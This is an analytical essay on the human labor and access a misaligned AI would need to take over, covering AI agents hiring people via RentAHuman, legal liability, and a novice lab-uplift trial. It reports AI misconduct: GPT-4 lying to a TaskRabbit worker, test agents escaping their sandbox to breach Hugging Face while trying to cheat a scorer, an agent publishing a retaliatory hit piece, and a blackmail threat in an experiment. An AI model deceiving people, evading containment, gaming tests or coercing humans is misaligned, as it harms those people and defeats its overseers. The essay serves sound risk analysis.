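# The human labor and access a misaligned AI would need from recruited helpers

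## What a hostile AI would need from people

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Researchers who worry about such systems ask whether one, or several together, could gain control that people can no longer reverse. That outcome is called a takeover, and it need not involve killing anyone. Software has no hands, legal identity or official position, so the AI would need people to do certain things for it or let it use things only a person can hold. A helper is anyone whose work or access serves the AI's plan, whether or not they know it. Most of the debate concerns how capable the AI would have to be and why it might turn against people. Less of it concerns helpers, a subject Krook (2026) calls under-researched in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a legal analysis of AI systems that hire people.

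### What works through a screen

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a browser, email or a payment account to carry out multi-step tasks by itself. In Krook's example, a chatbot asked about trains from Paris to London names the best one, while an agent also books the seat. The same tools let an agent write and run code, order goods, fill in forms, send instructions to people and pay them.

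Writers on AI takeover usually imagine an AI more capable than present agents but with the same kind of access. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes a "powerful AI" with every interface that a person working virtually has: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It has no physical body, but it can order materials, direct experiments and give directions to people. Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, similarly starts from an AI that can do whatever a remote worker at a computer could do.

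The comparison with a remote worker is useful, but it overstates the AI's resources. A human remote worker also has a passport, a bank account, a home address and usually an employer, and relies on all of them without noticing. An agent has none of these until somebody supplies them. Krook points out that an agent can hire a person on an online labor platform such as Fiverr or Upwork only after a user has given it card details or a login. It can then message and pay workers without further help.

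Amodei considers AI's lack of a physical body the best counterargument to his worry, but he does not find it very strong. An AI could take over existing robots, including self-driving cars, or speed up the design of new ones. He also doubts that control requires much physical presence, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. In a footnote, he adds that AI systems could manipulate large numbers of people, or "simply pay" them. If he is right, an AI without a body could still act in the physical world, but it would depend on people or machines to do so.

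### Four kinds of need

The most obvious gap is **physical work**, such as lifting, carrying, repairing or driving. Krook cites a February 2026 posting in which an AI agent sought someone to buy a cold Pepsi and hand it to the agent's user at a door in Barcelona, a job of thirty minutes at most. Almost any adult in the city could have done it. Other physical work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that nobody has written down, so far fewer people can do it.

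**Presence and custody** take hardly any effort from the helper. Someone has to be at the door to accept a courier's parcel, and a computer needs a room, a socket and a person who lets it stay there. The helper provides an address and continued possession. Possession also gives the helper some power, because whoever houses a machine can unplug it a month later.

Owning things, signing contracts and using a bank also require a **legal identity**. An agent can complete a bank's application form in seconds, but the bank must then verify the customer's identity (often called a "know your customer" check). Current law, as Krook explains, treats an AI system as software or property. The agent therefore has no legal identity for the bank to verify, and the account has to be in someone else's name.

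The last kind is **authority**, the power to approve or command that comes with a position. When a hospital's purchasing manager approves an order, the storeroom, the accounts department and the supplier all act on it. An AI agent could draft and send the same order, but they act on it because the manager approved it. A forged message can imitate that authority until someone checks with the manager and discovers the forgery.

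One person can meet several of these needs. A laboratory technician does physical work, holds a key to the building, takes in deliveries and may have the right to sign for supplies. An AI with the technician's cooperation would have all four, within the limits of the technician's job. A single task may also need several people. Setting up a rented office, for example, may require a tenant to sign the lease, a landlord to approve it and somebody to carry in the desks.

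### Labor, access and what the helper knows

The four kinds rest on a distinction between labor and access. Labor is the work a person does, measured in hours. Access is what a person can provide because of who they are, such as use of a building, an account, a signature, or an office. If one driver refuses a job, another can take it, and two drivers can move twice as many boxes as one. But only the account holder can lend an account, and once it is open, a second holder adds little. An AI with plenty of money could probably solve a labor shortage by hiring, but a shortage of access would leave it dependent on particular people or on theft.

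Helpers also differ in what they know. An unwitting helper does not know the purpose of the work, and may not know that an AI asked for it. A knowing accomplice understands that they are serving a harmful plan. Insiders are people who already have access that others lack, such as a key, a password or the authority to approve requests. The term refers only to their access, so an insider can be either unwitting or a knowing accomplice.

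English criminal law has long dealt with people who do harm without knowing it. Krook recalls *Saunders and Archer*, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she unknowingly passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder, but not the wife. Lawyers call someone in her position an innocent agent, and the law holds the person who planned the act responsible. Krook worries that if an AI planned the act, there may be nobody to hold responsible. He also describes workers who suspect something but prefer not to ask. A court may treat that as willful ignorance and find them guilty. Such workers make accomplices hard to count, because what they knew may come out only at a trial, or not at all.

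A user can also become a helper without meaning to. In one of Krook's invented cases, a user tells an agent to make a lot of money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires people online to establish a company, arrange its finances and organize meetings in person. The user didn't want a pyramid scheme, but has supplied the means of payment and perhaps the name behind it. Together, these people meet most of the needs described above, though none of them set out to commit a crime.

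Helpers are much harder to find if they must know the plan. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) challenges security analysts' usual assumption that an attacker recruits confederates for physical tasks slowly, through criminal forums, encrypted messages or personal contacts. Its evidence is an online marketplace where software can hire people directly. The argument applies to labor that looks ordinary, but is much weaker for an insider's access or for work whose purpose the worker would have to understand.

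### Counting one parcel

The question of how many helpers a misaligned AI would need may not have a single answer. Suppose an AI agent orders a laptop and pays a stranger to wait for it at home, sign for it and put it in a cupboard. The stranger believes the order comes from a small business, and the job takes half an hour.

| Way of counting | The collected parcel |
|---|---|
| Distinct people | One, if only people the AI asked for help count; several, if the driver and the warehouse staff count as well |
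| Hours of work | Half an hour |
| Specialists or anyone | No specialist; anyone with a suitable address |
| Aware or unaware | One unaware helper, no accomplice |
| All at once or in turn | One person at one time |

The driver counts as a helper under the broad definition because the driver's work serves the plan. But the driver would have made the round anyway, and the AI did not have to persuade anyone, so the narrower term "recruited helper" excludes such people.

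Suppose an AI agent needs people to receive ten parcels, each of which takes half an hour. If the parcels arrive on ten different days, the agent needs only one person at a time, whether one stranger takes them all or ten strangers take one each. If they all arrive on the same morning in ten cities, it needs ten people at once. The work takes five hours in every case, so an estimate in hours gives a fair idea of the cost but a poor idea of how many people might notice something odd and mention it to the police.

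An hour of help from someone who can repair a chip-making machine is worth more to the AI than an hour from someone who can only offer storage space, but the AI may have few such skilled people to choose from. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* (TAI stands for "transformative AI") argues that an AI would face a harder task if it had to enslave or persuade everyone with the skills to keep its machines running than if it needed only a small, selected group, because people with those skills are spread around the world.

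### Harm without a recruited helper

An AI can do some harm without recruiting anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI describes the incident as evidence that AI agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

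The agents didn't hire or persuade any people to help them; they worked with one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. That does not resemble an attempt to gain control over people.

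These figures have limits. METR, the outside team, spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which it describes as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI limited the review to June 26 through July 13, and virtually all the transcripts METR reviewed dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI's account is the only one for the days after July 13, when agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

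Still, the intrusion shows that an AI can sometimes get access without a helper. Credentials are data, and the agents obtained some that belonged to Hugging Face users and to the company's own systems without anyone handing them over. An AI cannot copy physical entry to a building, manual labor or a place to keep a machine in the same way. The agents did not have to find these things, because OpenAI's staff had already housed and powered the computers and started the tests for their own reasons. Those staff could also stop the agents, and OpenAI began shutting the runs down after a security alert on July 19. An AI can therefore do serious damage with no recruited helpers, but a takeover has to survive people's attempts to shut it down, and the July intrusion did not.

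### From one person to tens of millions

Estimates of how many people a hostile AI would need range from one, a stranger who unwittingly does a single job in a published scenario, to the tens of millions whose work supports data centers, power and chips. The estimates differ so widely partly because they measure different things. The low figure counts people the AI must recruit to carry out a decisive act, while the high one counts people whose work keeps the AI running before and after that act. Most of these workers would not need to be recruited, since they go to work anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, rely on people continuing to work in this way. In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they guess that an AI could "piggyback on human infrastructure" until it had built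 something better.

How long a hostile AI would need people depends on when it could become part of a "self-sufficient AI", a term introduced by Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators in the Hugging Face case, in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* she defines it as AI systems joined to factories, mines and robots so completely that they could maintain and reproduce themselves if all humans were gone. Before that point, AI Impacts argues, an AI that killed everyone would also doom itself, because nobody would be left to run the power grid or replace worn-out chips.

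Both questions come up in a study by the policy institute RAND, which its researcher Michael Vermeer described in Scientific American. His team listed four things an AI would need to do to cause human extinction: adopt that aim, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without people afterwards. Takeover would require less, because an AI that took control and kept people working would not have to meet the last condition. Such an AI could recruit few helpers and still depend on an enormous amount of human labor.

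Estimates of how many people the AI would need differ partly because writers are answering different questions, and partly because they disagree about what the AI could do for itself. Someone who expects it to invent a way to do without the chip industry within months will estimate that it needs far fewer people than someone who expects it to depend on experienced engineers for decades, even when both have the same takeover in mind.

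## The RentAHuman marketplace and other cases of AI agents enlisting people

There is now some evidence on Amodei's suggestion that AI systems could "simply pay" people. An AI model hired a stranger in a test in 2023, and since February 2026 AI agents have had a marketplace built for hiring people. The records of both cases are patchy, and people were more involved behind the scenes than the headlines implied, but the cases still give some idea of which jobs an AI can get done for money.

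### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known early case dates from before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, was testing whether the model could get a person's help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block software. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Boing Boing's *gpt 4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023) recounts that the worker asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot. The testers had GPT-4 reason out loud, and it reasoned that it should hide what it was and make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped with the CAPTCHA.

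The testers had arranged most of the hire beforehand. According to the Alignment Research Center's record, they told GPT-4 in the prompt that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that it wanted to use 2Captcha, a service that solves them. They gave it the task of hiring a human to open an account there, and supplied a login for TaskRabbit. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a critical blog post by thinkingaides, adds that the testers provided a debit card with $250 on it, which explains how GPT-4 could pay. A human overseer watched the exchange and could step in. GPT-4 itself contributed the conversation, including the lie, which the testers had not suggested.

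The episode is therefore poor evidence that a model would think of hiring someone, but better evidence that it could manage a worker once people had given it an account, a card and the idea. The worker, an unwitting helper, asked the right question, got a false answer and apparently had no way to check it.

### How a job runs on RentAHuman

On TaskRabbit, GPT-4 had to pass for a human client. RentAHuman invites software to do the hiring openly. Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and Patricia Tani built the site in a day and a half and launched it on February 1, 2026, according to Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. The startup investor's listing, Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, gives the company a team of three. (Krook credits a different founder and dates the site to 2025, but the other two sources agree on Liteplo and 2026.)

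A developer first connects an agent to the site through either the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, or an API, an interface that any program can call. The agent can then search for workers, post jobs, message applicants, book people and fund their pay, according to API Evangelist's directory entry *Rentahuman*.

The agent can search the profiles by location, skill and hourly rate, and write to someone who looks suitable. If it finds no one, it posts a "bounty", a listing that sets out the task, the price and the number of people wanted. People apply and the agent chooses among them. The site then holds the client's money in escrow while the worker does the job. Afterwards the worker uploads proof, typically a photo with a time stamp or location data. The agent checks the proof against its instructions, and if it approves, the site releases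 the payment.

RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, offers the same steps to human clients, who can pick a worker themselves or "let your AI agent make the match". Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how many of the clients are AI systems.

The agent still needs somebody else's money to pay workers. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported that at launch the site paid only in cryptocurrency, and few people who signed up had connected a wallet to receive it. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), an Iranian lawyer who examined the payment page found that by July it used ordinary cards and bank transfers. Banks check identities, and they also shut out some workers. When the lawyer signed up from Iran, he saw a notice that bounties were not available in his country.

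Most of the jobs have been small. In the site's first days, The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* found offers of $100 for holding up a sign in a crowded place and $5 for photos of things an AI might find "fascinating or confusing", and described the whole site as probably a joke. Semafor mentioned counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton for $100 an hour. By July, according to JURIST, the paid tasks included checking that a shop's address existed and finding and watering a tree that looked dry. In October, iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) still described the jobs as usually brief.

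One of Semafor's examples comes closer to what a hostile AI would need. An agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. The job was trivial, but the agent had found a physical shortage and hired someone to fix it.

### Sign-ups and finished jobs

The company publicizes the number of people who have signed up, which is much larger than any figure for work done.

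| When (2026) | Sign-ups claimed | Demand or finished work |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, early February | 81,000 workers (The News International) | About 80 active AI agents |
| Mid-February | 539,000 workers (*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*) | 303 public listings with 12,049 places |
| March | More than 590,000 workers (Becher) | 11,300 "bounties"; about 5,500 jobs done |
| July | 776,000 people (JURIST) | No figure |
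| Latest home page | More than 787,000 profiles (RentAHuman) | No figure |

Growth has slowed sharply, from more than half a million sign-ups in the first two weeks to about 200,000 in the five months from March onward. A profile is also free and carries no obligation. The company told Y Combinator that after two weeks it had 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue. If all of it came from the $9.99 subscription that Becher describes for verified accounts, about 2,000 people were paying, or one user in 250.

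The figure of 5,500 finished jobs comes from Tani, the co-founder. Even if each job had gone to a different person, fewer than 1% of registered workers would have had any work by March. Becher recounts that Reece Rogers, a WIRED journalist, offered himself for hire and heard almost nothing from agents, even after cutting his rate to $5 an hour. When clients did respond, he found supposedly autonomous bots whose human founders were steering them to promote AI startups. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), apparently an account of the same attempt, says the reporter earned nothing.

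The number of jobs on offer was also probably smaller than reported. Semafor wrote of more than 11,000 job ads, and Becher of 11,300 active bounties. On February 20 the home page reported 12,049 bounties. For their paper *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, the independent researchers Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar downloaded all the public listings that same day and found only 303. A single listing can ask for hundreds of people to do the same thing, and together the listings offered exactly 12,049 places. The site was evidently counting places, so the press figures probably represented a few hundred separate jobs.

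### What 303 listings contained

Mehta and Deshkumar's study is the most detailed outside look at the marketplace. It covers 303 listings dated February 5 to 20, and each record showed the task, price, number of applications and submission channel. Posters submitted 204 of the listings through the ordinary website and the other 99 (32.7%) through programmatic channels, with 47 using the Model Context Protocol and 52 using the API.

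A person can write a short script that posts through the API, so a programmatic post does not prove that an autonomous AI was behind it. Mehta and Deshkumar found other signs of automation. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds between them, and many listings reused nearly the same title. Some told workers to send results to an address on the poster's own computer, which only a program running there could read. These signs show that software posted the listings, but a simple script would leave most of them too. The researchers call 32.7% a lower bound because a bot can also use the ordinary website. That holds for automated posting, but the share posted by AI agents acting on their own initiative could be much lower. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* reported that people often seemed to be setting up or testing the tasks.

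The job posts most likely to have come from agents acting for themselves are unusual. An account named Cursor Agent, apparently a coding assistant working inside a programmer's editor, posted seven software and design jobs, perhaps without the programmer's knowledge. Another account offered $90 for a 3D modeler to design the shell of a robot companion, explaining, "I need a body." The post gave exact dimensions and drew 31 applications. Mehta and Deshkumar consider this evidence suggestive but say they cannot rule out a human operator.

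Workers could not tell from a listing's poster-type label whether a person or a program had posted it. The label read "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including, by the researchers' count, every one posted programmatically.

#### How many places anyone filled

The paper's figures for completed work are inconsistent. Its text reports that 295 of the 303 listings (97.4%) had found at least some of their workers, which can't be right because the paper also shows 168 listings still open and 50 canceled. The 295 must refer to places for workers, since Mehta and Deshkumar trace 194 of them to just nine listings. On that reading, workers had filled 295 of 12,049 places, or 2.4%. One of the paper's tables gives 0.8% instead, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

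The number of applications is also uncertain. The text gives 50,953, but the breakdown by channel adds up to 29,953. The lower number fits the percentages printed beside it, so it may be more reliable. Either way, the supply of willing people far exceeded demand, with about 100 applications for each filled place on the lower count and about 170 on the higher.

A filled place does not guarantee finished work, and a "completed" status is even weaker evidence of it. Of the 37 listings with that status, 35 showed no filled places, so some clients had simply closed them. One of the researchers tried a harmless job, following a public Instagram page, and submitted a screenshot as proof, but the client never accepted the application or paid.

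Physical work, the site's selling point, made up less than a tenth of the jobs in the sample. The paper reports that workers could do 91.7% of the jobs remotely and that 8.3% required someone to be in a particular place. However, it counts only 14 on-site jobs out of 303, which is 4.6%.

#### The abusive listings

The two researchers separately read every listing and marked whether it was relevant to security, then sorted the relevant ones into six classes of abuse. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (which measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 being perfect) of 0.86 on relevance and 0.81 on the class of abuse.

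| Class of abuse | Listings | Median pay per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | $13 |
| Identity impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 |
| Authentication circumvention | 1 | $60 |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | $4 |

The classes add up to 35 listings, about 12% of the sample. In a later test of simple screening rules, however, Mehta and Deshkumar count 51 abusive listings, about 17%, and do not explain the difference. The $25 they give as the median price of the abusive listings is actually the median for all listings, after they removed two joke offers of around a million dollars each. Most of the abusive listings offered less than $25.

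Some of the requests classed as "abuse" are mild. The reconnaissance class includes a photograph of a glacier and calls to a public library about its opening hours, and both coders marked the delivery of a cold Pepsi in Barcelona as relevant to security. They reason that an agent able to order these errands could order more sinister ones in the same way. They may be right, but the listings do not show anyone doing so. The fraud classes are better evidence of bad intent, though many of those listings were posted through the ordinary website, and so perhaps by human fraudsters.

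The site appeared to have no moderation in those first weeks. The screening rules, simple checks on wording and price, flagged 52 listings, one of them wrongly. The researchers wrote the rules for the same 303 listings, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would work on new ones. Still, it suggests that the site could have caught the crudest cases with little effort.

### Who answers for a crime in pieces

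Most people who do an errand for an AI agent know only about their own task. If the errand is part of a crime, a court has to decide who is responsible. Krook examines this question mainly under English law, starting from the innocent-agent principle of the poisoned-apple case.

Krook sets out five scenarios: a misaligned agent, a criminal user, a user nobody can identify, a group of users, and a chain of agents that direct other agents. In each he considers the liability of the user, the AI agent, its developer and the hired worker, which makes 20 outcomes. Liability is clear in only one, for a user who deliberately set the agent to commit a crime. Ten depend on what the party knew, intended or neglected. He finds no liability in the other nine. That count somewhat overstates the gap in liability, because five of the nine concern the AI agent itself, which current law could not convict in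 any scenario.

The misaligned agent is the hardest case. The user asked for something lawful and did not intend a crime, and the developer did not foresee one. The workers are guilty only if they knew what English courts call the "essential matters" of the offense. If none of them did, nobody can be convicted of the crime. JURIST's commentary reaches a similar result from the general principle that criminal guilt usually requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. It notes that an agent with a broad goal can issue an unlawful instruction that its user never wrote or saw. It also notes that an unpaid worker may not know whom to sue, since an agent cannot be a party to a contract.

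When the user is anonymous, the worker may be the only person the police can find. Krook suspects that the police would have a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible, much as they have arrested people hired online for Russian sabotage. The worker's legal position would still depend on what they knew.

Krook proposes to close part of the gap with strict liability, under which people are liable for harm even if they did not intend it. He compares the user of an agent to the keeper of a dangerous animal, who is liable under the Animals Act 1971 if it escapes and hurts someone. He concedes that the comparison is weaker when an agent has never misbehaved before, because the user had no reason to think it dangerous. Companies that develop agents without proper testing could be liable as organizations, even if no single employee foresaw the harm. He rejects punishing the AI agent itself,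 because a user could open a new account and start the same agent again.

He also expects that courts may start to require reasonable care from the workers. For example, if an agent asked someone to accept a huge transfer of money, that person would have to make inquiries first. With a misaligned AI, this could matter more than the rest, because the threat of punishment would deter its helpers even if it did not deter the AI. More of them would ask what a job was for. But the TaskRabbit worker did ask, and a duty to inquire helps only if the worker can check the answer.

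### Enlisting people without paying them

An AI might also persuade or pressure someone into helping. Krook argues that agents can persuade, deceive and manipulate people just as chatbots can, and his most serious example is an English court case. In December 2021 a mentally ill man, Jaswant Singh Chail, told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he meant to kill the Queen, and it encouraged him. He was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him on royal grounds, and the judge who sentenced him in 2023 found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he had gone ahead.

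The case shows that a chatbot can strengthen a person's resolve to do something extremely dangerous, even when he isn't paid and loses his freedom for it. It does not show recruitment, because Chail brought the plan to the chatbot, which had none of its own. An AI that needed a particular task done would have to find someone vulnerable to its influence, persuade them to take on the task, and keep them reliable enough to finish it. Someone in Chail's condition would be a poor choice for any task that required care or secrecy.

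In a second case, from February 2026, a coder rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then wrote and published what the coder called "a personalized hit piece" about him. He took it as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. Krook also cites an Anthropic experiment in which an AI system used a related tactic, threatening to reveal a user's affair.

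Pressure of this kind can expose the AI. The coder had already refused to cooperate, and he responded to the attack by publishing an account of it, which drew public attention to the agent. A worker who turns down a $25 errand has no similar reason to tell anyone. Threats may still succeed against people who have more to hide, and those who give in are unlikely to report it, so failures are probably overrepresented among the known cases.

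### From errands to harder work

The evidence is fairly strong that an agent could recruit people for errands. An agent with a funded account can describe a simple job, offer a modest sum and expect many people to apply. In February the listings covered 46 countries and 78 cities. Hiring ten strangers to receive ten parcels on the same morning, as in the earlier example, would probably cost a few hundred dollars. The main doubt is reliability, because few places were filled and little is known about who turned up. An agent could deal with that by hiring two people for each parcel, but then twice as many people might remember the job.

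The company that runs RentAHuman can remove a listing, block an account or give its records to the police, so an agent that relied on the site would depend on the company not looking closely. Fiverr and Upwork are alternatives, but the companies that run them can also intervene. An agent could easily replace the people it hired on these sites, but it would have trouble replacing the accounts and payment services it used to hire them.

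The evidence is thinner on risky work. People did apply for jobs that should have made them suspicious. One of the listings that Mehta and Deshkumar classed as account fraud drew 87 applications, and the single listing for authentication circumvention drew 79. But applying takes only a moment, and some applicants may not have read the instructions or may have backed out once they understood them. The data don't show how many would have done the work, or how many would have continued after a first warning from a bank or the police.

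Longer jobs are rarer still. One impersonation listing asked for about 30 hours at $60 an hour, and a related post from the same source attracted 72 applications. The listing came through the ordinary website, so a human probably wrote it. Y Combinator's listing mentions experiments that would require continuing work, such as an AI-managed laundromat, but includes no information on how long anyone stayed or how much the company's own staff helped. An agent that needs the same person every day for months has to deal with illness, boredom, mistakes and requests for a raise. The marketplace pays for single tasks and does not yet offer much evidence that an AI can handle these problems.

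The skilled jobs on the site were mostly computer work, such as programming and 3D design. An advanced AI would need the least help with these because it could do them itself. It would lack manual skills, and the people who have them usually work with equipment that belongs to an employer. The ratio of a hundred applications to every filled place doesn't show how many applicants could run a laboratory experiment or repair a machine in a chip factory, or how many had access to the room where the machine is kept.

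## Laboratory work by novices, specialists and machines

Laboratory biology is a harder test of what an AI can do through other people than the errands on RentAHuman. Some takeover scenarios depend on it, and few people who apply for a $25 job online could do it unaided. An AI without trained staff could guide beginners through the work, pay a company that employs specialists, or send instructions to automated equipment. Researchers have tested both beginners and automated equipment in real laboratories, using harmless materials. In both cases, other people had to provide a great deal before the AI was of any use.

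### Tacit knowledge at the bench

A laboratory protocol lists materials, amounts and times, but it rarely describes what a healthy dish of cells looks like or how to handle one without contaminating it. People usually learn this tacit knowledge by working next to someone who already has it. Engineers in chip factories also depend on tacit knowledge.

Biologists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, think people exaggerate this barrier. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) starts with three kinds of tacit knowledge. "Weak" tacit knowledge is judgment that an expert could put into words but seldom has. "Somatic" knowledge is muscle memory and other physical skill. "Communal" knowledge is spread across a team, so no single member could pass on all of it. An AI trained on a wide range of text can probably supply much of the weak kind in conversation.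 But it cannot give a helper physical skill, and a helper who works alone has no team to learn from.

Jia and colleagues consider it more useful to ask how long each skill takes to learn.

| Skill | Time a beginner needs |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a whole protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
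| Adapting a protocol to other equipment or another scale | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They argue that a great many people could learn the skills near the top of this list. American universities awarded an estimated 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year, some still in high school, enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. But most of those people had teachers and a working laboratory, so the numbers are weak evidence of how fast someone would learn alone with a chatbot.

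### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial there in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. In one, 76 people had internet access with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests.

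Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocol or technical help. The participants had to work out a method, then pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The researchers called the middle three the core sequence because they model the main steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

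Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.759). AI users did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% of those without AI, but this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. AI users also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

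Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards used a Bayesian model to combine the limited evidence from all five tasks into one estimate. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI, though the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85%. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

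AI users also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues report that AI users had a higher completion rate than other participants on 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, while Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the count as 16 of 17. On either count, the models seem to have helped people more with starting the work than with finishing it.

Part of the problem was how people used the models. Two in five AI users never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment is often the quickest way to describe it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that text has to describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users came to see the models as less helpful, while people without AI became more confident that it would have helped them.

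#### What the trial can rule out

The result surprised most forecasters. Experts and skilled amateur forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for even higher rates, so the low completion rates left the trial with too little statistical power. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. This evidence makes a large effect unlikely but leaves a moderate one quite possible.

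In the trial, about one in 19 participants with AI finished, which works out to some 3,000 scheduled hours of laboratory time per finisher. As a rough estimate, an AI that relied on beginners would need to keep a fair-sized group working for two months, and nearly all of them would fail. Even the finishers had done separate exercises, with the DNA work simplified, rather than one project from start to end.

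None of the participants had to find a room, equip it or order supplies. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), puts its cost at $1.9 million and says it took the full attention of four people for more than a year. Much of that went into designing and running an experiment, so it is not an estimate of what a secret laboratory would cost. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that their participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project alone.

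### Later models

Companies have since replaced every model used in the trial. Nobody appears to have published a second randomized trial of this size with newer ones, so the evidence about the difference is indirect.

The most informative analysis is *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), a joint SecureBio and RAND study in which Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague read the AI group's transcripts and notebooks from the trial. They focused on the DNA task, which begins with choices that a person can make entirely on a computer. Only 29 people started the bench work with choices that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, which suggested that most of them had failed at the bench, but many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones.

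That makes bad advice a larger part of the explanation and poor manual skill a smaller one. Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of the errors they found and handle badly worded questions better. Their findings suggest that trials with more advanced models could find a bigger benefit. The 41% could overstate beginners' skill at the bench, though, since people who made the right choices on the computer may also have been more careful in the lab, and more than half of them still failed there.

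Other evidence comes mainly from tests on computers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, discusses the trial alongside a study of digital biology tasks in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many test questions are no longer very informative about what models can do, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a benchmark, described in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, that is based on 100 routine laboratory tasks and tests how well agents interpret raw experimental data. An agent that can work out why an experiment failed would help with skills that take people years to learn, but the benchmark does not require anyone to perform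 the experiment.

The trial may also have understated what the models it used could do. METR's co-author notes that people need time to learn to use an AI well, and that other companies may take months to build useful tools around a new model. The trial tested only beginners, and the same author thinks a trial with teams of experts would be much harder to run. This gap is serious because experts can check an AI's advice and might gain more from it than beginners would.

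The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* surveyed forecasters, who judged that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI in laboratory work, it would go with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They apparently saw laboratory skill as one obstacle among several.

### A laboratory that GPT-5 directed

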